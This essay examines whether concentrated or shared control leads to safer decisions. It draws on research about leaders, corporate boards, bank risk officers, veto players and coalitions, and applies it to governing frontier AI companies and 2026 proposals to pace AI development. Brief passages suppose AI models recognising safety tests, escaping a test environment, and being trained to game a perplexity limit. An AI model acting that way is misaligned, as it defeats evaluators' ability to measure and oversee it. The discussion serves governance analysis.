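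Their data cover 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, because the killers may have been reacting to events. They had enough data to study 57 of the rest. For each death, they compared growth in the five years before and the five years after, then checked whether the change, up or down, was unusually large for that country.

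The variance of these changes was 31 percent higher than normal, while the average change was almost zero. To convert this to an effect on growth, let σ be the standard deviation of a country's random yearly growth and θ the standard deviation of what leaders contribute. Replacing one leader with an unrelated one multiplies the variance of the change by 1 + 5θ²/σ². With σ at about 6 percentage points, the extra 31 percent implies θ is about 1.5 points of growth a year. Over a decade, a difference of that size would make an economy roughly 16 percent larger or smaller.

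The deaths of autocrats raised the variance by 62 percent, which implies a θ of 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes that had them. It was also much larger for autocrats without a legislature than for those with one.

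The random timing of the deaths makes this strong evidence that individual leaders matter. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and when Jones and Olken repeated the test with false death dates five or six years before the real ones, they found nothing unusual. The finding is weaker evidence that the missing checks were the reason, because autocracies also differ from democracies in how they choose leaders and how easily they can remove bad ones.

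Poverty does not seem to explain the difference. The poorest countries showed no effect of leaders, perhaps because a weak state cannot carry out its ruler's plans. But a frontier AI company has skilled staff, plenty of computing power and a product it can change for millions of users at once, so a bad decision at the top can take effect quickly.

Knowing that leaders vary also does not help anyone pick a good one. The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings point out in *Leader Value Added* (2020) that the evidence from leaders' deaths reveals little about any particular leader's contribution. Similarly, an AI company's board cannot easily tell whether a chief executive with five successful years has good judgement or was lucky, and it may find out only after giving up its power to intervene.

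### Who starts wars

Jones and Olken found no unusual change in the number of wars after a leader's death, but wars are so rare that 57 deaths might be too few to reveal a change. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared types of dictatorship in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She distinguished personalist regimes, in which nobody can punish the leader for a foreign policy decision, from regimes in which powerful insiders can. She also distinguished civilian insiders from military officers.

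Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Weeks gives two reasons to expect personalist rulers to be more belligerent. Nobody can reliably restrain or remove a ruler who is too eager to fight, and the people who become personalist rulers tend to have traits that make them more likely to use force. A board that could dismiss an AI company's founder would help with the first problem. It would do little about the second if the industry mostly rewards founders who like taking risks.

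Military juntas show a limit of shared control. A junta's leader answers to a group of officers, who are less sceptical of using force than civilians are, so their power to restrain the leader does less to prevent wars. A safety committee of executives whose bonuses depend on new releases might have the same weakness.

This comparison is more open to selection bias than the study of deaths. Countries with hostile neighbours may both fight more often and be more likely to end up under generals, which would make juntas look more aggressive than they are. Starting a conflict is also not always a mistake, so the number of conflicts a government starts is a better measure of its willingness to act than of its judgement.

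### How a ruler escapes his partners

Insiders can restrain a ruler only while they can still threaten him. The political scientist Milan Svolik analysed how they lose that power in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). About two-thirds of the dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means after the Second World War fell to coups by insiders, rather than to popular uprisings or foreign armies. A ruler therefore has equally good reasons to share power with his allies and to weaken them whenever he can.

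Suppose the allies hold offices worth 10 to them, and the ruler wants to reduce that to 6. A coup would restore the 10 if it succeeded and leave them with nothing if it failed. If it has a 70 percent chance of success, it is worth 7 on average, so the allies would fight, and the ruler holds back. If he first puts loyal officers in charge of the palace guard and cuts that chance to 50 percent, a coup is worth only 5, and the allies give in. They are now weaker, so his next grab will be easier.

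In Svolik's model, the allies cannot see everything the ruler does, so they may miss a grab for power until it is too late to resist, or mistake an innocent appointment for one and stage a needless coup. Parties, councils and regular meetings help with both problems by making it easier to see whether the ruler is keeping to the bargain. But a ruler who has made sure that any coup would fail can ignore the council or stop calling its meetings.

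Company directors don't need soldiers to remove a chief executive, so they risk far less by standing up to one than a dictator's allies do. But they too need timely information and a threat they can carry out. A founder could weaken both in small steps, for example by replacing independent-minded executives with loyal ones and then having the safety team report to one of the loyal executives instead of to the board. No single step would seem worth a crisis, and the directors might not object until they had lost the staff whose support they needed.

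### Chief executives with more power

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested whether concentrated power also makes companies' results more extreme. They argued, following Sah and Stiglitz, that a chief executive who has to compromise with colleagues will make fewer very good and very bad decisions. They studied 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only manager on the board, or combined the top titles, either by being both chair and president or by chairing a company that had no president or chief operating officer.

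| Sign of power | Share of company-years | How much further monthly stock returns strayed from the market's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Founder is chief executive | 9% | 18.5% |
| Chief executive is the only manager on the board | 29% | 4.6% |
| Chief executive combines the top titles | 41% | No significant difference |

Companies with powerful chief executives performed no worse on average. Companies run by their founders were more profitable than others, while those with only one manager on the board were less profitable. Companies with powerful chief executives were among both the best and the worst performers of the period. Adams and colleagues therefore warn against designing company rules around isolated disasters, since weakening the chief executive also makes spectacular success less likely.

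The effect depended on the industry. Power made almost no difference to stock returns in industries where managers have little room for choice, such as oil refining. In industries where they have more, such as industrial machinery, all three signs of power were associated with more variable returns. Frontier AI probably belongs in the second group, because its products are new, regulation is light and competitors disagree about what to build next.

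Extreme returns could also lead companies to concentrate power. A company in trouble might give one person more power to act faster, and a successful chief executive might use the success to gain more power. Young companies are also more volatile and more likely to have a founder in charge. Adams and colleagues controlled for company age and size, and checked whether the concentration of power or the extreme returns came first. Extreme returns became more likely after a chief executive became the only manager on the board, but extreme returns did not lead to more chief executives becoming the only manager.

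They also predicted which companies would have a founder in charge from the number of founders and whether those founders had died before 1992, since later performance could not have changed either fact. With this method, the estimated effect of founder control was about four times as large. The larger estimate calls for some caution because companies whose founders have died may differ from others in ways that these controls miss.

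Board Agenda (2021) reports research by Bris and Zargari that attributes only about 2 percent of the variability in stock returns to chief executives, so they may matter less than the previous result suggests. The two results are compatible, because most changes in a share price come from the market, the industry and luck, and many chief executives have little freedom to do anything unusual. An effect that accounts for 2 percent of the variance also has a standard deviation about 14 percent as large as that of the returns, which is a lot of money at a big company.

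Powerful chief executives may even be an advantage when conditions are uncertain. Zheng, a researcher at Oxford's business school, found that boards dismissed them less often in uncertain times, and that they performed better without receiving higher pay. Zheng suggests that they can act faster and are more willing to share information with the board. This may be because a leader who doesn't expect to lose the job over bad news has less reason to hide it. If so, an AI company whose board threatened to dismiss the chief executive after every incident might hear about fewer incidents. But Zheng measured company performance, and a chief executive can raise profits by taking risks that fall on other people.

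A powerful leader can also reduce the spread, as the owner who fears dying would by halting a project. The data on large companies suggest that this does not usually happen, but they do not rule it out for a particular founder.

### A separate chair

A common proposal for limiting a chief executive's power is to have someone else chair the board. The chair usually sets the agenda and leads the board's review of the chief executive, so a person with both jobs helps evaluate their own performance. In Adams and colleagues' sample, the chief executive was also chair 86 percent of the time.

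In *Meta-Analytic Reviews of Board Composition, Leadership Structure, and Financial Performance* (1998), Dalton, Daily and colleagues pooled 31 studies and found little evidence that separating the jobs of chief executive and chair is systematically linked to financial results. This fits the weak effect of combined titles in the table above. Both findings concern money rather than safety, so a separate chair might still prevent a rare disaster without changing average profits.

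The results may be weak partly because the roles are often separate only in name. Adams and colleagues note that the chair is frequently the previous chief executive, who stays on while the successor learns the job. Such a chair may share the successor's view of the company and may even have chosen the successor. Selection also confuses the comparison. A new chief executive often becomes chair only after doing well, so companies with combined roles can look better simply because their boards promoted people who were already succeeding.

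Having another director who understands the business may matter more than having a separate chair. Adams and colleagues also found no link between the chief executive helping to choose new directors and the variability of results. They suggest that outside directors are not involved from day to day and depend on the chief executive for information. But returns were steadier when a second manager sat on the board. At an AI company, a director who runs the safety research and sees the test results first-hand might therefore be a better check than a distinguished outside chair. However, that director's career might also depend on the chief executive, who could then discourage open disagreement.

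### Risk officers in banks

Evidence from banks is more relevant to AI safety, because banks employ people whose job is to prevent large losses. A trader can earn bonuses for years from a bet that usually pays a little and occasionally loses a fortune. Few outsiders can tell that the profits don't come from skill until the bet fails. The chief risk officer is supposed to notice the bet earlier and stop it.

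In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 American banking groups that held 78 percent of the industry's assets in 2007. They scored each group every year on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also scored the board's risk committee on its experience and how often it met. In about 69 percent of cases, the committee had no independent director who had worked in finance.

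The main measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 percent for a typical bank. Banks with stronger risk controls in 2005 and 2006 had smaller extreme losses, fewer bad loans and higher returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher risk-control score in one year was followed by smaller extreme losses in the next.

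Cautious banks may choose both strong risk officers and safe investments. Ellul and Yerramilli found some sign of this, since the banks that did worst in the 1998 Russian financial crisis still had weaker controls in the following decade. They therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture, but a bank could still have become more cautious and changed both at once. To address this, they predicted changes in a bank's controls from changes at similar banks, and concluded that shifts in attitude could not explain the whole link.

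The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible. It required listed American banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that the law forced to make these changes with banks that had already made them. It also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it, which should have been similar in most other ways.

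Neither the committees nor the officers made banks safer. Risk fell in the years after the law passed, but it fell no further at the banks that had to make the appointments than at other banks. One of the two methods gave weak evidence that having a chief risk officer increased risk. Some banks may have treated the new posts as a nuisance, or filled them with people who could not spot serious problems. Others may have felt safe enough with an officer in place to take bigger risks.

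The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Under Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so the remaining differences between banks were in the officer's rank and pay and in the board committee. The law could force a bank to appoint a risk officer, but it could not make the chief executive listen to that person. The forced appointments are the closer parallel to a rule that every AI developer name a safety officer. On this evidence, such a rule would probably achieve little unless the officer also had senior rank, direct access to the board and the power to delay a release.

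Decisions the board makes in advance may also matter. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks, found better performance at banks whose boards had adopted formal practices for setting how much risk to accept. Before anyone has a finished model to sell, an AI board could likewise set a limit on the danger it would tolerate.

### From bank losses to AI disasters

Even the bank studies measure something much milder than the AI outcomes people fear. The worst 5 percent of trading days come about a dozen times a year, while an AI disaster might happen only once. A check that limits ordinary bad days may fail against an entirely new danger, and stock market data can't rule that out. The leader-death study has a related limit because it measures economic growth, which can recover under the next ruler.

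The number of companies also matters, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of twelve companies has a 5 percent chance of having a leader reckless enough to release a dangerous model, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will do so. If sharing control cut the risk to 1 percent per company, the overall chance would fall to 11 percent. These figures assume that the companies choose independently, which would be less true in a race that pushed all twelve committees towards the same release.

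Narrowing the range of decisions also helps only if the typical decision is safe. If most directors underestimate the danger, a committee will be wrong more often than one of them alone, as the jury theorem implies when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

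## Do vetoes cause gridlock, and is gridlock safe?

A check on a leader gives someone else the power to refuse, and people who can block one another may agree on nothing. Opponents of shared control call this gridlock. Supporters reply that doing nothing may be the safest course when a technology is dangerous. Which side is right depends on how much the decision-makers disagree and on which activities continue while they argue.

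### Three players and one rule

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compared governments by a single property, their capacity to change policy. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose AI safety rules lie on a scale from 0 (no protection) to 10 (very strict), and the present rule is at 4. Each veto player prefers some point on the scale and accepts any change that brings the rule closer to it. A player who prefers 6 is 2 points away from the present rule, so she accepts anything between 4 and 8. A player who prefers 8 accepts anything from 4 upwards. Both accept anything between 4 and 8, so they can agree to tighten the rule.

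If a third player prefers 3, he accepts only points between 2 and 4, so 4 is the only point all three accept. No change is possible, even though two of the three want much stricter rules.

The distance between the players' preferences matters as well as the number of players. A dozen players who all preferred something between 6 and 8 could still tighten the rule, while two who preferred 3 and 8 could not. A large safety board whose members think alike may decide more easily than a company and a regulator who want opposite things.

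As AI progresses, an unchanged rule can protect people less each year. For example, a rule that gives outside testers two weeks with each new model might work well until models learn to recognise the tests. Suppose progress makes the present rule worth only 1. The player who prefers 3 now accepts anything between 1 and 5, because everything in that range is at least as close to 3 as the present rule is. The other two players accept all of that range, so an agreement is possible again.

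| What the present rule is worth | What the player at 3 accepts | What all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 to 4 | Only 4 |
| 3 | Only 3 | Only 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

A worsening default can eventually restore agreement. When the rule's protection falls from 4 to 3, the least cautious player has exactly what he wants and refuses every change. The others can win him over only once protection falls below 3. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls it "drift" when a policy's effect changes but its text doesn't. After 2009, Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years, and inflation removed about 30 percent of its value. Legislators who had wanted a lower minimum got one without a vote, so they had little reason to bargain.

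The new rule also depends on who proposes it. With the default at 1, the player who prefers 6 could make a final offer of 5, and the others would do no worse by accepting, although 5 is stricter than the original rule. The player who prefers 3 would offer 3. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found evidence of the proposer's power in Oregon's school districts. If voters rejected the school board's budget, spending fell to a level set by an old formula. In some districts, that level was too low to open the schools. Boards generally won larger budgets where the fallback was worse.

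Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, apply similar reasoning to international agreements. They expect little progress until the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and argue that a crisis can "weaken vetoes". For instance, the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis led to stricter international rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties and agree on unacceptable risks now, so that they can act quickly in a crisis. But in both cases countries acted only after the damage was done. They could recover from the banking crisis, which may not be true of a disaster caused by AI.

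### Labour laws in Western Europe

The main test of the theory concerns ordinary legislation. Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, studied laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in about fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He took the full list from an International Labour Organization database and counted a law as significant if it was described in a legal encyclopedia.

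Governments whose parties disagreed widely consistently passed few significant laws. Governments whose parties agreed passed more on average, but the number varied a great deal, because a government that can change the law may not want to. Governments also passed more significant laws if they lasted longer, or if they differed sharply from their predecessors and so had more to undo.

This supports the claim that vetoes slow change, at least on an issue where left and right have well-known positions. People are harder to place on a scale of AI safety, because members of the same party or company often disagree about it. Counting laws also doesn't measure whether they were good. A government that passed no labour laws for ten years may have blocked bad ideas along with good ones.

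Few researchers have repeated the count, partly because it is hard to separate important laws from minor ones. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour market reforms in industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000. He added the assumption that the responsible minister controls what the cabinet discusses, and argued that other veto players limit how far the minister can move policy towards his own party's goals. His results supported this argument. An AI company's chief executive may have a similar advantage over the board, since the executive usually decides which proposals the board sees and when.

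Ganghof warns that the results of veto player theory depend on whom researchers count as a veto player and what they think each one wants. *Equilibrium Veto Players* (Ganghof and Eppner, 2016) compared 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015 and argued that institutions with equal formal vetoes differ in how much they constrain governments. Two AI safety committees with identical charters could differ in the same way. The theory also assumes that players care only about policy, but a party may block a bill it likes because it expects voters to blame the government for the failure.

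Coalitions can also act boldly. Oktay (2022) reports in *Governing Abroad* that nearly 90 percent of postwar governments in Western Europe have included two or more parties. Some of these coalitions have joined military operations, while others have postponed decisions or weakened them. Oktay's study of thirty European countries links the difference to the coalition's size, the ideological distance between its parties, and their relations with the opposition.

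### Waiting for the other side to pay

In the three-player example, deadlock arises because no change suits everyone. Groups can also fail to act when all of them would gain from it. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen explained how this happens when governments let inflation or debt grow for years before dealing with it. For example, after the First World War, the French left wanted a tax on wealth to restore the public finances, while the right wanted the burden to fall elsewhere. Inflation hurt both sides, but it continued until 1926.

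In Alesina and Drazen's model, two groups lose something every month until the government carries out a reform. The first to give in pays the larger share of the reform's cost. Neither knows how badly the delay is hurting the other, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in first. Eventually, the group that suffers more from the delay gives in.

In a simplified version, delay hurts both groups equally and both know it. The group that gives in first loses 7 points from the reform, the other loses 3, and each month of delay takes 1 point from both. A group gains by waiting another month if the chance that the other gives in that month, multiplied by the 4 points saved, is more than 1. The two sides are in balance when each has about a 25 percent chance of giving in each month, which produces an average delay of two months. If the losses from reform were 9 and 1, the saving would be 8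 points and the average delay four months. If both groups lost 5, neither would gain from waiting and they could agree at once.

Larger losses from delay also shorten the wait. If both groups lost 2 each month, the average delay in the first case would fall to one month. *Who Adjusts and When?* (2006), by Alesina and two colleagues, later tested the theory on a large group of countries. It found that governments were more likely to stabilise their economies during a crisis, soon after taking office, or when the executive faced fewer constraints. The finding about constraints supports the case for unitary control, but it concerns a reform that nearly everyone knew was necessary, whereas people still disagree about whether AI development needs to slow down.

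Companies that want a slower race face a version of this problem. The first to pause loses customers and researchers, while its rivals gain business and also benefit from the added safety. An agreement to slow down equally would remove the reason to wait for others to pause first, but the companies would have to agree on what counts as an equal slowdown.

### How coalition partners keep their bargains

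Coalition parties face a second difficulty after they strike a deal. Each ministry usually belongs to one party, and its minister can ignore the deal while the other parties are busy elsewhere. Parties that expect this may refuse to make a deal. European parties have developed several ways to monitor one another.

The simplest is a written coalition agreement, which settles disputes before the government takes office. The political scientist Robert Thomson studied Dutch governments between 1986 and 1998 and found that parties were more likely to fulfil an election pledge if the coalition agreement included it. This may be partly because parties write down the promises they all found easy to accept.

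Parties also place junior ministers in departments that a partner runs, where they can keep watch on the minister and see drafts while they are still easy to change. Michael Thies's *Keeping Tabs on Partners* (2001) found that parties in Italy and the Netherlands, and factions of the ruling party in Japan, did this more often than chance would explain. It did not find this pattern in Germany.

German parties could also use their parliament's strong committees. Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg studied more than 300 government bills in Germany and the Netherlands. When a bill concerned an issue that divided the coalition, parliament examined it for longer and changed more of its articles. Their book *Parliaments and Coalitions* (2011) added Denmark, France and Ireland. Conflict between partners led to more changes in the three countries with strong parliaments, but not in France or Ireland, where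 parliament had less power to rewrite ministers' bills.

This is good evidence that partners check one another and correct what they find, but weaker evidence that the checks prevent deadlock, because nobody can observe which deals the parties would have abandoned without those checks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes something close to a junior minister for AI companies. The first step of his plan is for each company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can verify its commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators are more neutral than junior ministers, who come from a rival party, but they may have less reason to search hard for violations.

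The French and Irish results suggest a limit to this plan, because an evaluator who can only report has even less power than a weak parliament. Coalition partners can also bring down the government if a minister cheats. If an AI company caught a rival breaking an agreement, it could publicise the breach or start racing again, which would return everyone to the situation before the agreement.

### When disagreement means carrying on

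Gridlock keeps the default outcome in place. Disagreement therefore stops the training of more powerful models if training them requires everyone's approval, but lets it continue if imposing a limit requires everyone's approval.

Consider four companies whose leaders each have a 70 percent chance of favouring a pause, independently of one another. If a pause needs all four, because none will stop while a rival continues, it happens only 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴), and development continues the other 76 percent. Now suppose the leaders have the same opinions and the same vetoes, but the law already forbids further training and all four must agree to resume it. Each leader has a 30 percent chance of wanting to resume, so training resumes less than 1 percent of the time (0.3⁴).

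Political systems with many vetoes are therefore safer only where existing law forbids the dangerous activity. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would make prohibition the default for the largest training runs. The companies have no comparable rule among themselves and can keep training while they negotiate.

If one company's directors cannot agree on its next training run, that company may stop by default, but the default for the industry is still to carry on.

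### Four endorsements in nine hours

The companies' leaders are closer to agreement than one might expect from the race between them. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, endorsed the essay within about an hour. Altman endorsed it that afternoon, and Hassabis did so in the evening.

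All four had agreed on a direction but not on a speed, and in Tsebelis's terms, nobody knew which points on the scale each would accept. Amodei excludes the strictest points, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative. So neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants a default under which all development stops until everyone agrees.

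The second step of Amodei's plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) treats the companies' request for an exemption from that law as a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) welcomes Amodei's warning about commercial races but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

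A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone, as in Alesina and Drazen's model. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, therefore set too strict a test when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour or an election ploy. Both companies have nevertheless accepted some competitive disadvantage on their own. OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Amodei considered this substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

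Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave developers in China free to continue. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. They disagree partly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If one extra year is enough, a deal among a few companies could achieve a lot. If it takes ten, the Chinese government would also have to agree, which makes it another veto player.

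### A limit that everyone can measure

In November, OpenAI tried to make the general agreement more specific. Pachocki (2026), its chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations, so a lower score means better prediction. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November.

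Under such an agreement, the default would become "stop", because a company that reached the limit would have to wait until it met the condition. Until the companies sign one, every dispute about the details leaves the old default in place.

One dispute is over the unit of measurement. Models read text in fragments, usually words or parts of words, and companies divide it differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each giving it a one in four chance. A model that treats the word as one fragment has a perplexity of 4 on it, while a model that splits it into two fragments and gives each a one in two chance has a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make its models look much closer to any limit. The choice of unit could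 therefore decide which company has to stop first. This problem at least seems solvable, since outsiders could score every company's models on the same text and adjust for the fragments.

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The company published its own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity covers only pre-training and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same score for predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety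 problems.

Anthropic might have a commercial reason to reject a measure on which it would reach the limit first. But Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not measure progress made after pre-training, and proposed combining it with other measurements. The two companies disagree more about whether an imperfect limit is worth having than about the facts.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favour limiting how low a model's perplexity can go in pre-training because the delay would give more time for safety work, though they would prefer other limits. They show that a company could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would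 easily notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods and store them up, so progress could jump if the limit ended or somebody broke it. They would favour the limit more if it also restricted research on those methods.

The proposal does not specify who would decide when a company may pass the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If every company had to agree that monitoring was good enough, the most skeptical one could keep the limit in place. If each company judged for itself, the most confident would pass the limit first, giving its rivals a reason to follow. Larsen and colleagues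 would give the decision to an independent third party.

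## Does sharing a decision weaken responsibility?

A group that avoids gridlock can still decide badly if none of its members feels responsible for the result. Hamilton warned that shared power hides faults from the public. Sharing power can also weaken responsibility in other ways.

Suppose officials A, B and C can release a model if two of them approve. All three approve, and the model causes harm. The public may not be able to tell who wanted the release and who went along with it. Each official may also feel less guilty than a single decision-maker would. And if A expected that B and C would both approve the release anyway, she may have voted for a release she would have refused alone, because she thought her vote wouldn't change the outcome.

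These problems need different remedies. For example, publishing the votes would let the public know whom to blame, but A would still have little reason to think her vote mattered.

### Whom voters blame

Elections provide the most evidence on whether outsiders can assign blame. Growth, inflation and unemployment affect governments' popularity in many democracies, but earlier comparisons between countries had found only weak and inconsistent effects. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, Powell and Whitten (1993) explained this by differences in "clarity of responsibility", or how easily voters could see who was in charge. Voters rewarded or punished a government for the economy when responsibility was clear, as under a single governing party. The economy affected votes much less when a coalition or a divided legislature obscured who was responsible.

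Later researchers disagreed about how to measure clarity of responsibility. In *Is Clarity of Responsibility Important for Economic Voting?*, Royed, Borrelli and Leyden (2000) retested the idea with other indicators and more recent elections. *A cross-national analysis of economic voting* introduced a new index, because clarity can change within a country from one government to the next.

Voters under coalitions still assign blame. Political Science Now's *How Do Voters Navigate Complex Party Systems?* describes seven surveys in five countries, in which people judged a party's influence by its role in government and its share of seats. This shortcut is often sensible, but it can mislead voters when a small partner forced the decision. The public might similarly blame an AI company's chief executive for a release that the board insisted on.

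The comparison with AI is weaker for failures that stay inside a company. Governments publish unemployment figures every month, so voters at least know when something has gone wrong. If a model escapes its test environment and the company says nothing, outsiders cannot blame anyone, however clearly the company has divided responsibility.

### Coalitions and extreme foreign policy

Coalition governments should take bigger risks than single-party governments if sharing power frees politicians from blame, but should be more cautious if partners restrain one another. Kaarbo and Beasley (2008), in *Taking It to the Extreme*, compared the two kinds of government using 26,844 newsworthy actions by 21 parliamentary democracies between 1966 and 1989, such as verbal threats, grants of aid and military clashes. They scored each action from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative. To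 measure extremity from 0 to 10, they dropped the minus signs, so a very generous act can score as highly as a very hostile one.

Israel was largely the reason coalitions at first looked more hostile than single-party governments. It had coalition governments throughout the period, behaved more aggressively than the other countries and accounted for more than a third of all the actions. Kaarbo and Beasley therefore weighted the data so that every country counted equally. The difference in hostility disappeared, but coalitions still scored about 0.2 points higher on extremity, meaning they were both more cooperative and more aggressive than single-party governments.

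A drawback of weighting is that one action by Luxembourg, which had only 40, counts as much as 233 by Israel. However, Kaarbo and Beasley got a similar result when they gave each of 217 governments a single average score. The difference seems real but small, and it does not show that coalitions made more mistakes, because a bold peace offer also counts as extreme on this scale.

*Explaining Extremity in the Foreign Policies of Parliamentary Democracies* (Beasley and Kaarbo, 2014) analyses 23,438 actions from the same years to find out why coalitions were more extreme. With more controls, the gap between coalitions and single parties shrank to about 0.1 points. Beasley and Kaarbo also compared coalitions with one another, which is a better test of whether spreading blame encourages risk, because five parties can spread it more widely than two.

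| Feature of the coalition | Difference in cooperation (−10 to +10) | Difference in extremity (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One more party | 0.14 lower | None |
| A junior partner able to end the government's majority | 1.3 higher | 0.4 lower |
| Ten percentage points more of the seats in parliament | 0.26 higher | 0.1 lower |

These results give little support to the idea that spreading blame makes governments extreme. Beasley and Kaarbo write in their abstract that more parties promote extremity in coalitions, but their estimate for coalitions is 0.004 points per party, which is practically zero. They find a link only when they include single-party governments, and it is small, at about 0.05 points per party. Extremity also did not rise steadily with the number of parties, since cabinets of three and four parties were the most extreme and cabinets of five the most moderate.

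Beasley and Kaarbo found that coalition governments with more parties tended to behave with more hostility. Each party may have felt safer taking risks because it could blame the others, or the parties may have traded support for one another's favourite policies. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

The clearest result is that coalitions were more moderate and more cooperative when they included a junior partner whose departure would cost the government its majority. Beasley and Kaarbo had expected these partners, who are close to being veto players, to pull governments towards extreme policies. The result suggests that a safety committee able to block a release would restrain an AI company more than a larger committee that could only advise. But governments did not acquire these partners at random, so other differences between their countries may explain part of the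 result.

Other research gives further reason for caution. According to Beasley and Kaarbo, three studies (by Ireland and Gartner, Reiter and Tillman, and Clare) found that coalitions were no more or less likely than single parties to start international disputes. Palmer, London and Regan found no difference in how often disputes escalated, and Leblang and Chan found no difference in involvement in war. But Prins and Sprecher found that coalitions were more likely to respond in kind during military disputes.

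Researchers also cannot tell from counts of events what ministers were thinking, so Kaarbo (2012) added twelve case studies from Japan, the Netherlands and Turkey in *Coalition Politics and Cabinet Decision Making*. Her explanations include divisions within the parties, political calculation, and whether ministers could split an issue into parts.

### The blame for refusing

Junior coalition partners may hesitate to use their power because voters would blame them for the consequences. Coticchia and Davidson's *The Limits of Radical Parties in Coalition Foreign Policy* examines Italian decisions about military operations in Albania in 1997, Kosovo in 1999 and Afghanistan from 2006 to 2008. Each time, the centre-left government depended on small radical parties that opposed using force. These parties could have brought the government down but let the operations go ahead.

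Coticchia and Davidson argue that the radicals feared left-wing voters would blame them for letting the right into power. The radicals also cared more about domestic policy and could satisfy their supporters by joining protests. When the budget was at stake in 1998, they were willing to let a government fall.

Requiring everyone's agreement can distribute blame unevenly. If six directors must all approve a release, they share the blame for approving a dangerous one, but a director who alone refuses must answer to colleagues and shareholders for the lost revenue. Directors may then save their vetoes for the issues that matter most to them personally, which may not include safety.

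### A mouse or ten euros

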